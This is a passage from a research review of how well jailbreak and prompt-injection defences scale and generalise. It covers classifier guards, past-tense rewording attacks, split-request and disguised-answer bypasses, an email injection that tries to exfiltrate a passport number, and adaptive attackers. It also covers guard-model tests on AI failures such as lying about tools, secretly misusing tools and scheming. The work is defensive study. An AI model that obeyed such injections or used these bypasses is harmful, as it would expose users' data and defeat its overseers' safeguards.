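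The demonstration system was not necessarily weaker than the prototype. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, 4,720 hours of testing would turn up none about 28% of the time. Participants in the demonstration could also use an automated grader to check quickly whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to judge that without a grader.

### The 2026 successor

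Further testing showed that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. On hard science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

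Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final system, the small classifier is a linear probe on activations that the protected model already produces, so screening adds almost no compute. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

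Human testers attacked all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
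| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. It had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, but that rate is based on a single high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would still have found at most one in that many queries about half the time. The evidence is stronger that the newer designs are less vulnerable than the older one. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate.

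The tests also differed in ways that affect the comparison. The classifiers guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the cascade. It also gave the testers sample questions with grading guides, which helped them work more efficiently and may have made the newer systems look worse than they were. On the other hand, the table leaves out the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty programme found for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

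The reported savings in computation depend on the baseline. The final system uses over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the older input and output classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

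### How much came from data

Most of the successor's measured gains seem to have come from design and newer base models. The exchange classifier was an input classifier reused without special training, so its lower vulnerability rate probably owes little to extra data. One likely cause is that it evaluated the request and the answer together. Another likely cause is that it was larger than the output classifier that had previously evaluated the answers.

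The cascade was about as robust as the exchange classifier but used 5.4 times less computation. An updated version of the larger classifier, helped by more efficient software, accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. These changes made the classifiers more efficient to run without increasing the protection gained per training example.

The only direct result about data quantity is for the probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of their full dataset and found that using more, up to about two further doublings, did not improve it. This is a clearer plateau than most refusal-training studies found.

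That plateau probably reflects the limits of probes more than the limits of the data. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it has much less capacity to learn from extra examples than a classifier whose whole network can change. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned classifier lowered attack success further, even after more examples had stopped helping the probe. Both had learned from the same kind of data, but they tended to miss different attacks.

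Better data might still have helped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving future versions with automated red-teaming and examples closer to real traffic. But they never changed the content of the training set while holding the design fixed, so their results can't show how much such data would help.

### Later tests by outsiders

Outside testers keep breaking guarded systems, but they usually need longer than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models. According to UKTN (2025), the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between tests, about a fortyfold increase. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

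In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and one of OpenAI's input classifiers. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to defeat either. Later that year, CybersecAsia reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing.

These results don't include the amount of training data behind each defence, so they can't extend the scaling curves. They do measure the attacker's effort, which the tests of refusal-data size left out. By that measure, protection has improved a great deal, but unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies credited the improvements to investment in safeguards, since more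 capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak.

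## Whether gains carry over to unseen attack families

Developers can train a model only on attacks that someone has already found or thought of, so the value of the training depends heavily on how well it protects against other attacks. Researchers often call these "unseen" or "out-of-distribution", but an attack can fit either description and still be almost identical to one in the training data.

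### Degrees of novelty

An attack can be new to a model in four main ways, listed here from the least new to the most.

| What is new | Attacks in training | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The example | Requests in a Caesar cipher | Another request in a Caesar cipher |
| The variant | Requests in a Caesar cipher | A request in Morse code |
| The position or language | An optimised string at the end of an English prompt | The same kind of string at the start, or a prompt in Swahili |
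| The family | Optimised strings | Role play |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A model could learn to refuse requests in a Caesar cipher by recognising shifted letters, which would not help it with Morse code.

Most of the transfer results so far belong in the upper part of the table. The Rapid Response tests used new examples and new variants of known strategies, and the held-out attacks for Constitutional Classifiers used new transformations. In the Egida study, one held-out style came from a method that had also supplied training styles.

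### When "zero-shot" attacks are variants

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that learns to amplify or weaken the output of a fifth of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. It doesn't change the model's weights. The smaller training set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones: five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. The larger set had four times as many of each.

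The researchers tested the defence on nine types of prompt and describe six of them as "zero-shot", meaning that none appeared in training. But five of the six come from attacks that, like GCG, search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. One of these attacks is GCG itself, set to find a single string that works on many requests and models. The sixth type comes from PAIR, which instead rewrites the prompt in ordinary language.

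The table shows the share of attacks that OpenChat-3.5, the most vulnerable of the five models before the defence was added, failed to reject.

| Attack | No defence | 30 training examples | 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (in training) | 64.7% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Five relatives of GCG, average | 58.8% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks (in training) | 51.1% | 26.0% | 5.5% |
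| PAIR | 69.8% | 17.9% | 7.7% |

Success rates for GCG variants fell almost exactly as much as GCG's did, as one would expect from such similar attacks. PAIR's success rate also fell a lot, but its results look more like those for the human-written jailbreaks. Both kinds of prompt use ordinary language, so training on the human-written examples may have helped the model resist PAIR.

Across all five models and nine types of prompt, 3.4% of attacks succeeded with 30 examples and just under 1% with 120. Each doubling of the data roughly halved the rate, though nearly all of the improvement came from two of the models. This is a good return, but the average mostly measures protection against known families, because eight of the nine prompt types were either in the training data or closely related to GCG.

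### Moving an attack string

Howe and colleagues varied their attacks in a more controlled way. They trained classifiers against GCG attacks that placed an adversarial string at the end of the text, then tested them against attacks that used a different search method or placed the string elsewhere.

The attack most similar to GCG was BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds its string to the end of the prompt. After training against GCG, models of every size resisted BEAST better, roughly in proportion to their gains against GCG, and the improvement did not level off over the rounds tested.

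Training on a weak attack gave models much less protection against a strong one. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on random strings and tested them with GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that small models benefited from learning that a strange string at the end is suspicious, while larger models needed more sophisticated attacks to learn from. Random strings take far less computation to produce than GCG attacks, but the weaker protection limits how much computation a developer can save by training on simpler attacks.

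The researchers also tested GCG with its string moved to 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their gain from training, while smaller ones improved more slowly and some stopped improving. The size a model needed to keep its protection seemed to depend on the task. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept its protection when detecting spam, but not when choosing the more harmless of two conversations.

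When the researchers moved the string to the start of the text, no model of any size reliably resisted it. This result is less certain because they used only one random seed. The test took much more compute because a model can reuse its computations for the unchanged beginning of a text, but has to process everything again when the start changes.

A string of odd tokens is just as odd at the start of a text as at the end, so the models had evidently not learned to ignore odd tokens in general. A developer could probably close this gap by varying the string's position during training, but would first have to anticipate the need.

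Howe and colleagues also found that the defender gained little from additional computation against the attack used in training, and even less when the attack or its position was new.

### A change of tense

Simply rephrasing harmful requests as questions about the past defeated chat models that had been through extensive safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this on 100 requests. For example, "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" became "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version drew a harmful answer.

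The table shows the success rates according to GPT-4, with a second judge, Llama-3 70B, for comparison.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, second judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
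| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Making 20 attempts explains only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt already worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

Putting a request in the past tense is hard to classify by how novel it is as an attack. It is only a light rewording, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, which seems a bigger change. Yet the past tense worked as well on these models as an attack from a new family might. Evidently, a small change to the text can make a request very different from those the model has learned to refuse.

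R2D2, the model trained against GCG, had the highest attack success rate as judged by GPT-4. It also complied with direct requests more often than the other models did, so its training against GCG may not be the cause. A comparison of two OpenAI models is more informative. According to the second judge, GCG strings optimised on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense, a newer attack, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

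The researchers suggest that the future tense may have worked less well because the training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent. The attack worked best on topics such as hacking and fraud, and less well on harassment and adult content, where requests tend to contain more obviously alarming words. This fits the evidence that models partly learn to refuse particular wording.

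Attacks also succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, at rates of 84% and 78%. In successful attacks, the models often identified a request as potentially harmful but answered anyway because it was about the past. However, many of the answers were less useful to an attacker, offering, for example, general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

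Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. But the model's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% with the 2% mix and 22% with the 5% mix, and it reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mix.

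A few hundred examples were enough to stop this attack, but with a drawback. The test used new examples of an attack the model had just trained on, which is the lowest level of novelty, so it doesn't show that the repair helped against any other rewording.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, later tested some of the same models and found much lower success rates for past-tense requests, 5% against GPT-4o mini and 9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they used different requests, counted only answers with the highest possible harm score, and apparently tried each request once, so the lower rates don't show that OpenAI had fixed either model.

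### Several disguises or one

If training against one disguise protects only against that disguise, a developer could train on many at once, hoping the model learns what they have in common. Wu and colleagues built their dataset this way, disguising harmful requests with six methods: ciphers, computer code, less common languages, the past tense, personas, and ReNeLLM, which hides a rewritten request inside another task.

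To test the effect of mixing attack methods, the researchers trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same underlying requests. One copy was trained on every request in the past tense, another on every request disguised with ReNeLLM, and the third on a mixture of all six methods. The table shows attack success before and after training, counting only answers with the highest harm score as successes.

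| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense requests | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Persona requests | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV collection | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The model trained on the mixture resisted persona attacks much better largely, and perhaps entirely, because the mixture contained them and the other two training sets did not. The persona test is therefore mainly evidence for including an attack in training, rather than for variety. Training on past-tense attacks alone didn't help against personas at all.

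Training on ReNeLLM alone halved the success of past-tense requests, so some protection carried over to a different method. Training on the mixture protected against past-tense requests better than past-tense training did, even though the mixture must have contained fewer of them. The variety of attacks in the mixture seems to have helped beyond the benefit of including past-tense examples.

The DAN and JailbreakV prompts came from other sources, so they are a fairer test of attacks the researchers had not planned for. On these prompts, the mixture did only five or six percentage points better than ReNeLLM alone. This gain may still overstate the transfer to new families, because DAN prompts use role play, like the persona attacks in the mixture.

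The researchers also varied the topics of the harmful requests while holding the other kinds of variety roughly constant. A model trained on two topics did slightly better on those two than a model trained on all fourteen, but worse on the rest. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to give up a little protection against familiar requests to gain more against unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing examples that differ

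A developer who is limited to a few dozen attack examples should presumably choose ones that differ as much as possible. But two prompts that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same effect inside a model.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded a model's internal activations as it processed each one. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, prompts from supposedly different attack families often landed close together. Such a plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so the overlap may be smaller than it looks. Still, it suggests that a model may process a newly named attack much like an existing one.

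The researchers used a more detailed 25-dimensional version of this map to select training examples. Starting from one prompt, they repeatedly added whichever prompt was farthest from those already chosen. They then trained Mistral-7B on 50 to 100 attacks selected this way, or on the same number chosen at random, along with a fixed set of harmless instructions. They tested the resulting models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 2,000 from a set that combines several jailbreak techniques.

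Selected examples led to more refusals than random ones in all twelve comparisons, but only by 5 to 37 out of 2,000. On WildJailbreak, 80 selected examples and 90 random ones each led to 437 refusals. On the other test, 100 selected examples worked about as well as 103 random ones.

The number of examples had a much larger effect than how they were selected. Going from 50 to 100 random examples raised refusals from 125 to 461 on WildJailbreak and from 169 to 905 on the combined techniques. With so few examples, the model evidently still had a lot to learn from almost any attack. Selection might matter more once a developer has thousands of examples and most new ones are redundant, but Kang and colleagues did not test that.

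They also included all 32 families in the pool, so their experiment shows how to cover known attacks efficiently but not how well protection transfers to a new family. Since they counted only explicit refusals of harmful prompts, some of the gain could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

Some protection against jailbreaks may not require training on jailbreaks. In another experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained their defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts. Against GCG and PAIR attacks aimed at the defended models, the average rejection rate was 85%, compared with 59% for the same models without the defence.

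Different starting models probably explain why this result differs from the WildJailbreak results, where plain examples did little against disguised requests. Obidov and colleagues used chat models that already refused many harmful requests, and trained the defence to reproduce those refusals, which probably strengthened a tendency the models already had. The Llama 2 model in the WildJailbreak tests answered most plain harmful requests before the researchers added safety data.

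### A guard model facing unfamiliar failures

Developers rarely publish all the safety data behind their models, so outside researchers can't be sure that any given attack is new to a model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

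The researchers took models trained only on general text and trained them as guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They excluded seven kinds of failure from these conversations, then tested whether the guard models could recognise those failures. The general text might have described them, but the researchers argue that models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training. They also had a language model search a sample of the conversations for the excluded failures. It flagged between 0.3% and 7.8% of the sample, depending on the kind of failure, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes.

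Each guard model's threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. At that threshold, a guard model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar failures. The table shows its results on unfamiliar failures.

| Unfamiliar failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Answering a jailbreak | 46.3% |
| Lying about tools that are missing or have failed | 0.6% |
| Secretly using tools against the user's interests | 2.8% |
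| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |
| Scheming in its private reasoning | 37.1% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8%, but this includes the 90.8% for familiar failures. The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone is 31.3%.

Only the jailbreaks are attacks by a user. In most of the other conversations, the assistant misbehaves without being tricked, so these results measure transfer to unfamiliar harmful conversations in general, not just to new attack families. The jailbreak result is the most relevant to transfer between attacks. A guard model trained on ordinary harmful conversations, with hardly any jailbreaks among them, caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks it was tested on.

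Bigger guard models did only modestly better. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised the average for the seven kinds from 21.5% to 28.5%. In the Gemma 2 family, it rose from 21.4% at 2 billion parameters to 31.3% at 9 billion, but only to 32.9% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model. None of the six models caught any insecure code or more than about 3% of either kind of tool deception.

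### Separating diversity from resemblance

Training on more kinds of failure could help a guard model recognise an unseen kind in two ways. One of the added kinds might resemble the unseen one, as the two kinds of tool deception resemble each other. Or learning about many kinds might teach the model something more general about misbehaviour. Only the second would give a developer much hope of catching failures unlike any in the training data.

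Feng and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two effects. To test recognition of scheming, for example, they trained six guard models on the original data, each with one of the other six kinds of failure added. They then calculated the union score, which is the number of scheming conversations that at least one of the six models caught. They also trained a single guard model on the original data and all six other kinds together.

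Both approaches can benefit if one of the added kinds resembles scheming, but only the single model can learn from the combination of kinds. If it catches more than the union does, the extra catches should come from diversity.

| Unfamiliar failure | Original data | Union of six models | One model, six kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
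| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Diversity helped a great deal with scheming and secret tool use. For the other kinds, the single model did about as well as the union or worse. On average, the union already achieved most of the gain over the original guard model, so resemblance could account for that part. The benefit for scheming appeared with all six base models, but the benefit for secret tool use did not appear with all of them. With the largest Qwen model, the union caught 3.9% of secret tool use and the single model caught 0.5%.

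The comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of diversity. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold and flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so counting an alarm from any of them could flag up to 6%, compared with 1% for the single model. If allowed the same false alarm rate as the union, the single model would have caught more. The single model did have the advantage of training on more examples than any one model in the union, but the six added kinds together were only about a tenth the size of the original dataset.

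The results give little reason to expect that adding more kinds of failure to the training data will reliably protect against the next one. In the clearest case, a guard model trained on ordinary harmful conversations and six other kinds of failure caught fewer than one in fifty cases of insecure code.

### Flagging whatever is unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues also combined the guard model's score with a measure of how unusual a conversation was compared with the training data, a method that doesn't depend on guessing the next attack. One such measure, perplexity, is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the text low probability. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, is high when the guard model's activations are far from their usual range.

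Adding both measures to the 9-billion-parameter guard model raised the average for the seven unfamiliar kinds of attack from 31.3% to 39.2%, and the share of jailbreaks it caught from 46.3% to 70.0%. Tripling the guard model's size had helped much less. But the model still missed most tool deception and insecure code. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few suspicious tokens in an otherwise normal exchange barely affect it.

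The drawback is that the detector can also flag harmless conversations that are unusual. The original guard model flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers gave the detector 20 harmless Swahili conversations as further examples of normal use, it flagged only 7.6%, and its average success at catching failures did not change. A developer would have to make a similar correction for every unfamiliar but harmless way of using the model, though harmless examples are much easier to collect than examples of future attacks.

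## Attackers who adapt after training

Most tests of unseen attacks use a fixed set of prompts. The set may include attack families that were missing from training, but it isn't designed to exploit the weaknesses of the particular model being tested. A real attacker can try prompts on the finished model, notice which ones nearly work, and improve them. Researchers call these attacks adaptive.

### Why the two tests give different curves

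A fixed test measures how many attacks in a given collection still work, while an adaptive test measures how often an attacker with a given budget can find one that works. Training can bring the success rate on a fixed test close to zero while barely changing the rate on an adaptive test, because the adaptive attacker drops the prompts that fail and builds on the rest. When Lan and colleagues reran R2D2, for example, new GCG attacks on the trained model worked more than twice as often as those made in advance.

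When a model is tested on a fixed collection of attacks, the attack success rate tends to fall early and flatten near zero as training data increases. The curve may flatten because the collection has run out of attacks that work, so the model may still be unsafe and more training may still help. This happened to a benchmark of prompt injections, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so Anthropic stopped using the benchmark.

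A curve for adaptive attackers takes more work to produce because researchers have to search for new attacks on every version of the model, with the same budget each time. A poor search will make the model look safer than it is. Howe and colleagues ran these searches on classifiers. Published results for commercial models mostly compare successive releases, which usually differ in much more than their safety data.

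### Hidden instructions in Gemini's email

Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks in which the user is innocent. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise their latest email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Gemini should write the summary and ignore the instruction. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email function with the attacker's address and the correct passport number, so a program can check the result without relying on a fallible judge.

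The attacker doesn't know the passport number or what the user and Gemini have discussed. A single piece of malicious text, called a trigger, therefore has to work in many different conversations. The researchers developed triggers on one set of invented conversations and measured the success of the best one on another set. They used three automated attacks:

- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes many versions of a trigger in ordinary language and keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the intended function call.
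- Actor-Critic has one model suggest triggers and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a trigger and keeps the ones that make the call more likely.

Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to produce.

The same attacks supplied the training data for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They then gave a language model triggers from the three attacks as examples, and it wrote thousands more. To get the right answers, they reran Gemini on the successful attacks with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. They kept the answers that ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these answers with supervised fine-tuning and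 also used reinforcement learning.

The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar tests involve an unfamiliar tool. The researchers used the same three attack methods in training and testing, so the calendar tests don't involve an unfamiliar attack method.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
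| Email, new TAP triggers | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, new Actor-Critic triggers | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, new Beam Search triggers | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, new TAP triggers | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, new Actor-Critic triggers | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, new Beam Search triggers | 98.6% | 0% |

The fixed test makes the training look far more effective than the adaptive ones do. It consisted of 1,799 prompts whose triggers the researchers had optimised against Gemini 2.0, so it was adaptive only for the old model. Any large change to the model, even one without safety training, might have caused some of the fall from 92% to 18%. The fixed test also covered five other tools and more kinds of private data, so the two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable.

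Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of about 47% (in percentage points, from about 89% to 42%) across the adaptive tests. But an attacker can choose the best method, which still worked 53.6% of the time for email and 94.6% for the calendar. The calendar result may slightly understate the improvement, because near 100% even a large change in the odds of success barely changes the percentage.

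Training stopped nearly all the attacks based on random tokens but far fewer of those in ordinary language. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions partly offset its training. They had tested successive Gemini models since early 2024 and found that general ability improved greatly without a similar gain in resistance to injections. The comparison includes no version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, so the table can't isolate the effect of that data or of doubling it.

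### A warning in the prompt

The warning that Shi and colleagues used to create the training answers also worked as a defence. With the warning, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test only 10.8% of the time, even though the researchers developed the triggers with the warning in place. The rate was 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning.

A warning of a few sentences in the prompt protected the older model far better than training alone protected the newer one. Training still helped, since the newer model did better than the older one when both had the warning. But a product can't always use such a warning, because users sometimes want the model to share their private information with someone they trust. The researchers also think the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker wants only one function call, than it would against more complicated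 attacks.

An adaptive search doesn't always find the strongest attack. The researchers tested eight added defences, including the warning, against each of the three attack methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations, triggers developed against the undefended model worked better than triggers developed against the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without removing the underlying weakness. A careful test should therefore include attacks developed against both the undefended and defended models, and count the result of whichever is more successful.

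The difference between results against fixed and adaptive attacks also appears outside Gemini. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### Attack success across model generations

Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates by number of attempts, often using tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one such result for the model, which was released in late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much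 harder to attack than others.

Rates are lower on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, built from injections people submitted in public contests. The figures below come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
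| Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September. Over the same period, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with its usual classifiers, which pass some requests about cybersecurity or biology to the older Opus 4.8. The new attacks are the more likely cause, because the September card reports that passing requests to the older model did not weaken robustness on this benchmark. A score on a fixed set of attacks can therefore go out of date within two months.

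Even the September attacks were not written for the models in the table. Anthropic leaves out the models that contestants targeted, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but the low rates don't measure how well a contestant could do by attacking Fable 5.1 directly.

Results for OpenAI's models don't follow a steady trend. On the July version of the benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's own score for robustness against known attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

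### The same models against a stronger attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Shade has therefore adapted to the scenarios and the older models but not to the model under test, although Anthropic calls the test adaptive.

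In July, Shade succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both with reasoning turned on. If Gray Swan trained Shade against Opus 4.8, part of the difference could be because its attacks were better suited to the older model. By September, Gray Swan had a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios, again with reasoning turned on.

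| Model | Attempts that succeeded, older Shade | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with added filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The filter inspects text from tools before the model acts on it. The figures for the three larger models are hard to interpret because Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests. In the Fable 5.1 test, every successful attack was on an answer from Opus 4.8, and none was on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed about 64% of the requests, and those might have been the ones most likely to succeed.

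The comparison is cleaner for Sonnet 5 because none of its requests went to Opus 4.8 in the test with the older Shade. The stronger attacker raised the share of successful attempts from 0.3% to 19.47%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 7 to 36. Gray Swan did this by training the attacker more, without any change to Sonnet 5's training. A developer who had tested only against the older version might have concluded that more safety data would help very little.

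An even lower attack success rate had appeared in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. But in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Shade later succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8, so the perfect coding score was probably partly due to a weak attacker or easy scenarios.

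The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. That test included a filter and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With the same safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 had already failed in only one scenario. The model itself did improve, as the share of attempts that succeeded without the safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. However, Anthropic says it first developed these attacks by testing Opus 4.7, so they predate Opus 5.

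### Whether training data deserves the credit

Google DeepMind continuously runs its automated attacks against new versions of Gemini and uses the results for training. OpenAI built GPT-Red for a similar purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks this kind of training has made prompt injections much harder to carry out against recent models.

The system cards are consistent with this view but can't confirm it. Successive models differ in general ability, reasoning and other training, and some tests add classifiers or send requests to another model. To isolate the data's effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different amounts of it and run new attacks on each. The Gemini study comes closest, because the researchers describe the data and test the model both ways, but it compares the model only before and after training.

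### Measuring returns in attackers' time

Developers can also measure protection by how long an expert needs to break it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported a fortyfold rise in that time. Unlike a success rate on a fixed test, this measure can still show improvement after most known attacks have stopped working.

Anthropic hired outside testers to try to bypass Opus 5's safeguards and get its help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, but only with prompts specific to that task. It found no new universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed no tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker also failed to complete any, with 150 attempts per task.

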